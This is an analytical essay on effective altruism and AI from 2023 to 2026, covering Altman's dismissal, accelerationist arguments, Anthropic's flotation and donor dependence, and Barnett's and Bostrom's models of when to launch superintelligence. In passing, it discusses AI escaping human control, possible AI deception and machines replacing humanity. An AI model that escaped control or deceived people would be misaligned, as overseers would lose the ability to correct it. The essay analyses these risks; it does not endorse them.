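Most of the movement's money for AI policy went to people who worked on regulation rather than to campaigns for a pause. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in POLITICO that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in federal departments, congressional committees and senators' offices. He later reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

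Critics told Bordelon that the fellows drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that a licensing system for advanced AI, which some senators then favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work. An EA-linked donor had bought a good deal of access to policymakers, but the funding does not show what the fellows did with it. Even if licensing protected the leading companies from competition, it could still have slowed them down.

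### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Ilya Sutskever told him over a video call, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese magazine's account of Hao's book. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026) and gave the public almost no details.

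Four of the board's six members voted for the dismissal, and two of those four had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Sutskever and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties. Toner and McCauley could not have carried the vote alone.

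Many people nevertheless concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop AI. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, said the directors' "religion" of effective altruism had endangered the benefits of AI. There was some basis for the wider suspicion. A month earlier, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, and Altman had then tried to remove her from the board. When executives warned that the company might collapse without Altman, Toner replied that its collapse could be consistent with its mission. The turmoil also nearly led to a merger with Anthropic, according to TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was 'rushed'* (2025). This would have put OpenAI in the hands of its most EA-linked competitor, though Sutskever testified that he did not want it.

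Later accounts show that the directors had a more ordinary complaint, that they could not trust what Altman told them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists several examples. He told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. He did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he maintained that he did not profit from it. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

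Much of the evidence against Altman came from people with no known connection to EA. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both testified in Musk's lawsuit, to which neither was a party.

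A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair reported in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI, which had an interest in that conclusion, published only a summary. Trust and safety are also hard to separate in this case, because several of the disputed statements were about safety reviews. A board meant to stop dangerous releases cannot do so if the chief executive misleads it about what has been approved.

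The board lost within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati, who had criticised him to the directors and then replaced him as interim chief executive, was the first to sign the letter demanding his return, and Sutskever signed too. Murati said in 2026 that she thought the company would otherwise have fallen apart. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. The employees also stood to lose a lot of money, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

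Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Altman's side made EA a scapegoat, which distracted people from Altman's conduct and helped remove anyone who might oppose commercialisation. He also thinks the dismissal could have succeeded if the directors had explained their reasons at once. That is plausible, because their silence left employees and investors to guess why they had acted, and EA was easy to suspect a year after FTX collapsed.

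The affair also tested the strategy behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Two directors with EA ties, supported by some of the company's most senior staff, took part in the strongest action a board can take, but they could not make it last. Although OpenAI's charter put the mission above investors' profits, the employees and Microsoft could rebuild the company elsewhere.

### Effective accelerationism and Marc Andreessen

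The board's defeat delighted effective accelerationists, who had spent the previous year mocking the people they called "decels". The movement began on Twitter in 2022 under pseudonyms. Its best-known founder, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon and his allies argued from thermodynamics that the universe tends to produce life and intelligence because they are good at capturing energy, and that people should help by letting technology and markets grow as fast as possible. Some also welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity, a form of successionism. Cancers and wars use energy too, so the physics wouldn't show that this process is good even if it were correct.

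Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, gave the accelerationist movement a much larger audience with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023. The manifesto is 5,221 words long (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023) and mostly praises technology and free markets, which Andreessen describes as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever (Fortune, 2023). He argued that AI could transform medicine, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He concluded that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder" (404 Media).

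Andreessen's argument looks rather like an EA argument. He condemns people for deaths they fail to prevent, as Singer did with the drowning child, and treats those deaths as a reason to hurry, as Yudkowsky did in 2001. Like Bostrom, he also appeals to very large numbers of future people, looking forward to a population of 50 billion or more and then to settling other planets.

But an EA-style argument also has to include the lives that an action might end, and the manifesto includes only those that AI might save. Suppose AI medicine would prevent five million deaths a year, and slowing AI down would delay this by one year. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about one in 1,600. This calculation leaves out people not yet born. A critic in Fortune (2023)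 made the same objection without the arithmetic, asking about the lives AI could just as theoretically end. The critic also asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI down in medicine.

Andreessen had answered this in an essay that June, arguing that AI has no goals of its own and that the idea of it deciding to kill humanity was a "category error". If the chance of catastrophe is zero, delay does harm without preventing any catastrophe. So he needs to be almost certain about a question that divided the field's leading researchers, and in the manifesto he assumes he is right without arguing for it.

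He also doesn't compare AI with other ways to save lives, as an effective altruist would do first. If failing to prevent a death is murder, a billionaire who could buy more malaria nets but doesn't is also guilty, and Andreessen did not draw that conclusion. He uses reasoning that resembles EA's only where it supports his existing investments, and shows no commitment to EA's principles elsewhere, which is weak evidence that he borrowed the reasoning without accepting the principles. But economists and doctors also argue that people die when a useful treatment is delayed, so he could have found the idea outside EA. He named existential risk among the ideas he opposed, and his praise of markets has sources much older than EA. Effective accelerationists parodied EA's name and attacked the movement, but there is little evidence that they took their reasons from it.

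### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who took the danger seriously, made a stronger case for speed. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that he had angered managers by warning the board about poor security.

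In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, based on trends in computing power and training methods. Companies could then run millions of copies and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence, which would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought that if China got there first, its government could impose its rule on everyone, and that if China was only slightly behind, neither side would dare to slow down and make the technology safe.

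Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to build up a clear lead. He argued that it should protect AI companies' secrets from Chinese spies, build the power stations and data centres at home, and eventually put the work under a government project comparable to the one that built the atomic bomb. The country could then use part of its lead for safety research at the most dangerous stage. This resembles the plan in the EA Forum debate to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, except that Aschenbrenner wanted to speed up AI development first to make room for the pause.

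Whether that works depends on what China does. Suppose the United States would reach dangerous AI in 2030 and China in 2031. If the United States speeds up and gets there in 2028 while China stays on course, it has three years instead of one to spend on safety with nearly dangerous models to study. If China speeds up just as much, the United States still leads by one year, and the world has lost two years of preparation. An essay urging American officials to race for a decisive advantage gives Chinese officials a good reason to speed up too.

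The leader must also be willing to stop. Several American companies compete at the frontier, so none of them can use the country's lead over China to slow down without falling behind the others. Aschenbrenner expected a government project to solve this problem. But officials who had started the project to beat China would have to accept a delay when they were close to winning, on the advice of safety researchers who might disagree.

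His point about security is harder to dispute. If spies can copy a finished model, the country that paid for it has no lead, and careful companies gain nothing by finishing first. But accepting this doesn't require supporting a race, because better security helps whether AI development is fast or slow.

Aschenbrenner's case is probably the clearest sincere use of an EA-style argument for acceleration in these two years. He had worked for an EA fund and on a safety team, and he wrote about the survival and freedom of everyone. He had also made a related argument in a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, long before he could profit from it. He argued that faster economic growth might lower the total risk of extinction, because richer societies spend more on safety and so pass through the dangerous period sooner. His founding of an investment firm in 2024 to profit from the AI boom he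 was predicting is a reason for suspicion, though he could have been motivated by both profit and concern for humanity.

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had helped to make this idea respectable, but many people in Washington wanted to beat China for reasons unrelated to him or to EA.

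### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Gebru argue that people like Aschenbrenner, Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree much less than they appear to. They use the label TESCREAL for the ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they consider a single bundle. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, develops the charge Gebru made in her 2022 essay. On a web page of the same name, DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper as an answer to why so many companies want to build AGI at all.

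Gebru and Torres argue that builders and doomsayers share a vision in which superior minds, human or artificial, spread through space and create almost unlimited value. Someone who believes this may try to build AGI at once or to make it safe first, but either way treats it as the most important project in history. Gebru and Torres trace the vision to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which also hoped to improve humanity by producing more intelligent people. They think the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among those building AGI, who use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, and give up on building a machine meant to do everything.

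The early history of the Singularity Institute supports part of this, since the same circle produced both the warnings about superintelligence and some of DeepMind's first funding. The EA Forum debate also offers support. Manheim concluded from it that the vast majority of the disagreements were about predictions, not values. If he is right, a person who became more optimistic about controlling AI could move from wanting a total ban to opposing any pause without changing any moral view.

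Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the AI industry down, and Andreessen, who regards slowing it as murder, so it can't be used to predict what a person will do about AI, which is what most people want to know. Many members of the listed groups also reject the vision of settling space, and even a longtermist can want to prevent extinction without hoping for digital minds.

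The argument from eugenics is an even weaker reason to reject these views. Some early transhumanists, including the biologist Julian Huxley, were eugenicists, which is a good reason to look for the same prejudices in their successors. But the history of transhumanism isn't evidence about whether AI might escape human control, which is a factual question.

Like Gebru's earlier essay, the thesis better explains why a few founders were working on AGI before it looked profitable than why the world's largest companies joined them after ChatGPT.

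## 2025 to 2026: money, careers and opinion inside the movement

### Where the money goes

In his AFP interview, reported by eNCA, Zachary Robinson acknowledged that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause in the movement, but said global health has long received much more of the money.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) uses a public database of EA grants to break down the 2025 spending of Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. Of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

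Robinson was talking about the whole movement, though. For global health just to match long-term risks in 2025, all the other donors together would have had to give it $340 million more than they gave to those risks. That is possible, since GiveWell directs several hundred million dollars a year to health charities, although some of this comes from Coefficient and would be counted twice. Many GiveWell donors also just want a reliable charity and have never called themselves effective altruists. If they count as part of the movement, Robinson is probably right about its history, but "much more" is hard to defend for 2025.

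Coefficient has since promised more to both causes. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. Spread over three years, that would be $333 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient spent on all global health work in 2025. The same month, it committed $160 million to the AI safety organisation Resolution, its largest AI research grant to date according to Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026). That grant is larger than Coefficient's total global health spending in 2025, though it too may cover several years.

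Most of Coefficient's money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and other effective altruists have no vote on how it is spent, so these figures mainly reflect what the couple and their advisers think.

### Careers, and people who drop the label

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people work on advanced AI. It had become known for comparing causes, so that a student could weigh a career in AI against one in pandemic prevention or farm animal welfare. Some effective altruists took the change to mean that 80,000 Hours considered the comparison finished. But it still advises against most jobs at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

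Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, more because it wanted to advise rich donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz than because of its causes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster, but that he did not expect it to become "overwhelmingly dominant".

In 2025, William MacAskill wrote *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* in reply to people who considered EA a legacy movement and others who wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and giving. At universities, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups.

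MacAskill disagreed with both camps. He wanted effective altruists to prepare society for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. This included working on problems that AI safety researchers mostly don't work on, such as AI-assisted coups, AI's power to persuade, the welfare of AI systems, and the governance of space. He suggested that at least 30% of the movement's teaching material should cover causes outside its traditional ones, and that about 15% of its people should work on them, rising to 30% or more. He acknowledged that few organisations in these fields were ready to hire.

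His plan would focus EA even more on AI but make it less of an AI safety movement. The plan is reasonable for someone who expects such AI within ten years and thinks people will probably keep control of it, but someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has little reason to work on how space should be governed.

MacAskill also estimated that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares. Someone who went to work on AI safety in 2012 had probably turned down better-paid work, which was some evidence that they believed in the cause. Taking a safety job in 2026 no longer provides that evidence, though new recruits may believe in the cause just as strongly.

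People in AI safety have practical reasons to drop the EA label. It reminds politicians of Sam Bankman-Fried, and a broad alliance is easier to build without it. Some who have kept the label worry that an AI safety group may play down the risk of human extinction to attract talented recruits and well-connected allies, planning to return to the subject once it has influence. By then it may have hired so many people who never shared the original concern that it no longer wants to. Those who kept the label also worry that people who work only on AI safety have no regular occasion to ask whether the money spent on it would do more good elsewhere.

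The movement is hard to measure because AI researchers are leaving the EA label. If a thousand of them stop using the name, EA will appear less focused on AI safety, even though the same people are doing the same work with much the same funding.

Opinion also seems to have shifted among those who stayed. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the EA Global conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that he had found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" at first and now thought he had been totally wrong. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, said at the conference that people could interpret the movement's values differently and had to embrace those differences. People who travel to a conference are more committed than most, so neither remark is strong evidence of what the typical signer of a giving pledge thinks.

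### Anthropic's flotation and the pledges

Who pays for AI safety became a more urgent question when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before such a sale in the United States, is dated 26 October. On 18 November the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that trading began the next day while protesters outside demanded a freeze on AI.

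*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) uses the filing, along with estimates by TechCrunch and the Associated Press, to describe what the company, its staff and its founders intend to give away. The table values all of it at $83 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | Who controls it | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company, which owns the fund | No timetable yet |
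| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | $66 billion | Employees choose whether to give | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | The founders | Up to a year after the flotation |

The first sum is the most certain. According to the filing, Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the fund, equal to 5% of the company at the end of June. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises 50% above a set baseline, which TechCrunch took to be the IPO price.

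About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share that a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares directs $4 million to charity, which is a strong reason to give shares away instead of selling them. Other shareholders bear part of the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors included its charitable giving as a large non-cash expense.

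The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain sum. In the filing, Anthropic calls the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled on recipients, amounts or dates, and nobody could sue them for changing their minds. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people made rich by AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

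All these sums rise and fall with the share price. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. By TechCrunch's method, the fund and the employee scheme together were worth $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion at $87.64. That $12 billion drop is 1.5 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014.

### Who stands to receive it

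Much of the money may have nothing to do with EA or AI safety. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, a community charity and a firefighters' toy programme. An effective altruist would fund malaria nets in Malawi before toys in San Francisco. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI.

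The founders and their staff may choose differently with their own money. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed "what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good" on a drive to an event. Peter Singer hopes the new wealth will transform the fight against extreme poverty, and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to handle much more money. If donors share Singer's priorities, the flotation could make Robinson's claim about global health true again.

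But even a small share would change the much smaller field of AI safety. If 5% of the employee scheme's $66 billion went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $330 million a year, about two-thirds of what Coefficient gave to all long-term risks in 2025. If Coefficient kept giving at that rate, Anthropic's employees and the company's match would provide 40% of the combined total.

The most likely recipients of donations from Anthropic employees are safety researchers, policy institutes, groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and grantmakers such as Coefficient that advise other donors. Groups that want frontier companies to stop, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, will probably receive less. This would be so even without a company ban on such gifts, because people who think Anthropic should not exist seldom apply to work there, and employees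 tend to hear about charities from colleagues who also chose to work there.

### How dependence would work

An imaginary institute has 40 staff and a budget of $10 million a year. Anthropic employees give it $4 million in shares, Coefficient gives $3 million, and foundations unconnected to AI companies give the other $3 million. Its researchers conclude that companies should not let AI systems improve their own successors until outside inspectors approve.

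This would seriously harm Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the company's core plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Some employees might stop supporting an institute that opposed this plan. If the employees who give half of the Anthropic staff donations to the institute stopped, it would lose $2 million, enough to pay for eight of its 40 staff if costs are spread evenly.

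The donors who stayed loyal could also end up giving less. If a government adopted the institute's proposal and Anthropic's share price halved, the remaining employees' gift of the same number of shares would be worth $1 million instead of $2 million. The institute would have lost 30% of its budget because its proposal was adopted. This could happen without anybody being dishonest or vindictive. A director who foresees the loss may prefer a softer recommendation, and may sincerely come to think it is wiser.

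The institute could sell donated shares as soon as they arrive and keep a year's spending in reserve. This would protect it from a sudden fall in the share price but not from a lasting loss of donors. A limit on money from any one company's staff would work better but would be hard to meet. If the limit were 20% of its budget, the institute would need $16 million from other sources to accept the full $4 million.

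Coefficient's $3 million also raises a possible conflict of interest, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes the most obvious conflict, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if the shares rise, and outsiders cannot check whom it supports without knowing its name.

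### Do the donors favour regulation?

People who defend accepting money from Anthropic and its employees can point out that in 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards that would restrict Anthropic's own industry. Many employees joined because they feared AI, so they may support stricter rules than an ordinary foundation would. If a safety group refused their money, they could spend it on something less useful.

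The $40 million is good evidence that Anthropic accepts some regulation, but much weaker evidence that it would welcome every kind, because rules that bind all developers need not hurt Anthropic compared with its competitors. Mowshowitz infers from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone. Donors who hold that view could give generously to support common standards and still give nothing to anyone who wants Anthropic in particular to stop. A better test would be whether some employees, once they can freely sell their shares, give large sums to groups that say Anthropic should not build its next model.

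The EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, has hosted long arguments that Anthropic's wealth could capture the organisations meant to oversee it. Members of the movement also openly criticised the company when it dropped its promise to pause. These cases show that people can complain without being thrown out, but not that complaints affect grants. One regular reader of the forum complained that influential people hardly ever answer critical posts.

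Many of the critics also write in their spare time, so they have no funding to lose. Financial dependence would show up in the recommendations of organisations with paid staff. It would be a warning sign if groups that call for binding limits on frontier AI grew more slowly than similar groups that design voluntary standards, though a comparison over a few years would have to account for differences in quality and in what other donors wanted.

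More funders would help too. Governments now pay for AI safety research and testing, and established American foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund AI safety and governance work. They are more independent of Anthropic than Jaan Tallinn, who funds safety work with his returns from AI companies. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists learned from the collapse of FTX not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But 500 Anthropic employees are a less diverse source of funding than 500 unrelated donors, because a bad week on the stock market would reduce all their wealth at once.

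### Is EA funding itself?

Jacobin makes a broader complaint about where AI safety money goes. The article grants that buying malaria nets is better than a lot of other charity, but argues that EA has drifted from its principles and now gives priority to paying for a comfortable subculture around the technology industry. According to the article, AI safety lets funders spread money among like-minded people through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

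The article uses EA's own criteria for choosing causes to argue against prioritizing AI safety. It leaves importance aside but says that AI safety fails on tractability, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making advanced AI safe. It adds that a field containing a company worth $1.5 trillion can hardly be neglected, and repeats the older objection that safety research often makes AI more capable.

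The point about neglect rests on a confusion between spending on AI and spending on AI safety. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, and very little of that sum will ever pay for safety research. If a town's chemical industry grows a hundredfold and its fire brigade only doubles, fire safety is more neglected than before. Anthropic still has far more to spend on safety than any charity, so donors have good reason to prefer work that a company would never pay for, such as outside testing or campaigns for regulation.

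The lack of a plan is a better objection, but it isn't enough to support the article's conclusion. Researchers work on many diseases before anyone knows how to cure them. A donor who thinks AI could kill billions of people can reasonably fund research with a low chance of success, along with policies that would slow AI down until the research succeeds. It would be much harder to defend funding research that has little chance of making AI safe and a good chance of making it more powerful.

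The charge of self-funding is partly credible because the results of AI safety work are so hard to measure. A charity that hands out bed nets can count them and measure how many children get malaria, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a fellowship prevented. Funders therefore rely on the judgment of experts, many of whom have held the same fellowships or worked for the same organisations, so the community could reward its friends for years without noticing.

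But money paid to a movement's members can still be spent to benefit others, just as cancer charities mostly pay cancer researchers in order to help patients. Salaries alone don't show whether outsiders gain. Coefficient's $150 million for global health and its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell are also hard to reconcile with the headline, since most of that money should reach people outside the movement. The criticism is much stronger against AI safety fellowships and conferences than against the movement as a whole.

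### Too close to stop it?

Connor Williams published his essay on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to lead the opposition to those companies. He thinks humanists should lead it instead.

The movement's personal ties to Anthropic support the first part, and now its financial ties do too. Thousands of staff have pledged shares to charity, and EA organisations hope to advise them. The movement therefore has a lot to lose if governments shut the company down, and this probably affects how hard its leaders push for a shutdown.

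Even a determined attempt from inside Anthropic to halt a dangerous model would face legal obstacles. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees in 2025 had close connections to EA, can generally appoint and remove a majority of the board. But the seven founders share 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders, and Mowshowitz concluded that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Trustees sympathetic to EA would therefore need the consent of the people who built the model to halt it. Mowshowitz also thought the trust seemed designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

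Williams's conclusion is weaker, because EA is not a single organisation that has to choose a side. An effective altruist who owns no Anthropic shares can campaign for a ban on superintelligence as freely as any humanist. Holly Elmore, who led protests against AI companies, came out of the EA movement. Williams's case is strongest against the funders and professional organisations, which have the most to gain from Anthropic's success and the most influence over which campaigns can afford staff.

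Replacing effective altruists with humanists would not by itself remove the conflict either. A humanist institute that took $4 million a year from Anthropic employees would face the same loss if it called for the company to stop. It might be more willing to accept that loss if its staff had no friends at the company and no hope that AI would create a better world than people could, but it would still need to replace the money.

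## 2025 to 2026: new moral arguments for building faster

Aschenbrenner's case for speed depended on a race with China. In 2025 and 2026, several people who knew the arguments for caution well argued for building AI faster because it might save people who are now dying, a reason that would hold even if nobody else were racing. Critics of effective altruism also began to worry about successionism, which they feared could lead people at AI companies to gamble with human survival.

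### Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced their start-up, Mechanize, in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise ordinary jobs, and its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to study where AI was heading. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Some effective altruists feared that Mechanize would become another Anthropic and mainly make AI more capable.

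Mowshowitz thinks the founders are wrong, but he wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that he could see why they did it. They believed that AGI was relatively far off, that its problems would be remarkably easy to solve, and that going faster would not make them harder, so they had little reason to hold back.

Barnett (2026) made a moral case for accelerating AI in an EA Forum post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He expects AI to bring better medicine and greater wealth to the billions of people now alive. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

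This is an EA-style argument because it counts everyone alive equally and compares building AI with waiting. It is harder to tell whether Barnett uses it sincerely, because he co-founded Mechanize, a company that profits from the conclusion. People who followed the founders' writing disagree about whether their views came before the company. Some remember the founders holding similar views well before Mechanize existed, while one pointed to an older comment in which Barnett described much the same future as doom.

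### A year of deaths against a point of risk

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The delay would therefore prevent as many deaths on average as it causes if it lowered the risk by 62 ÷ 80 = 0.78 percentage points.

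At this rate, a ten-year delay would lose 620 million lives, well short of Barnett's "nearly a billion", and would have to reduce the risk by 7.8 percentage points to break even. In his two examples, a ten-point reduction for a one-year delay is about 13 times what is needed, and a one-point reduction for a ten-year delay is about an eighth of it. Most people who count only present lives could agree with him on both examples and still disagree about any real proposal, which might depend on whether a year of extra safety work cuts the risk by half a point or by two.

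The 0.78 figure is also close to the highest this method can give. If AI had an 80% chance of going well and would then prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to 25 million more deaths, and the break-even figure would be 0.31 percentage points. Slow hospitals and drug trials matter less than one might expect. If cures take 15 years to reach patients, a year's delay makes that 16, and a year's worth of patients still miss them.

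By the same reasoning, a company that brings AI forward by a day would save up to 170,000 lives, but raising the chance of extinction by one in 47,000 would cancel that benefit. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the argument cannot justify a company like Mechanize without a judgment about how dangerous AI is.

Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. But people could not learn this way from an accident that killed everyone. A commenter called titotal agreed that society learns from technology as it spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very quick.

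Barnett also observes that current AI models treat their users well in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees no evidence that this is a deception. This is some reason for optimism, but it is weaker evidence about future systems that people could not correct if they turned out badly.

Another commenter, Guy Raveh, asked whether companies could speed up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down general-purpose language models. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the wider economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. He thinks only AI that can do most kinds of work would speed up progress that much, and that its usefulness is what makes it risky. If he is right, AI can't deliver the cures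 without the danger, and Mechanize is working on the dangerous kind.

Someone who cares only about people now alive can still take the risk seriously. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. By that measure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Funding safety research need not delay any cure, so someone who accepts Barnett's whole case against delay could still want governments to spend far more on making AI safe.

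### Bostrom's surgery patient

In early 2026 a much better-known author took up the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without an operation, though the operation might kill them at once. He considered only the interests of people who already exist, which left out the future generations that had made safety so important in *Astronomical Waste*.

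His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it raises life expectancy whenever

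(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom then worked out how long to wait. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. People should keep waiting as long as another year removes more risk than it costs them in ordinary deaths. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

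where p is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table applies it to nine cases.

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | Removes 10% a year | Removes 50% a year |
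|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Most of the delays are short. When safety work is slow, launching immediately is better under the formula even at a 50% risk of extinction, because deaths from old age during a delay would outweigh the benefit of the reduced risk.

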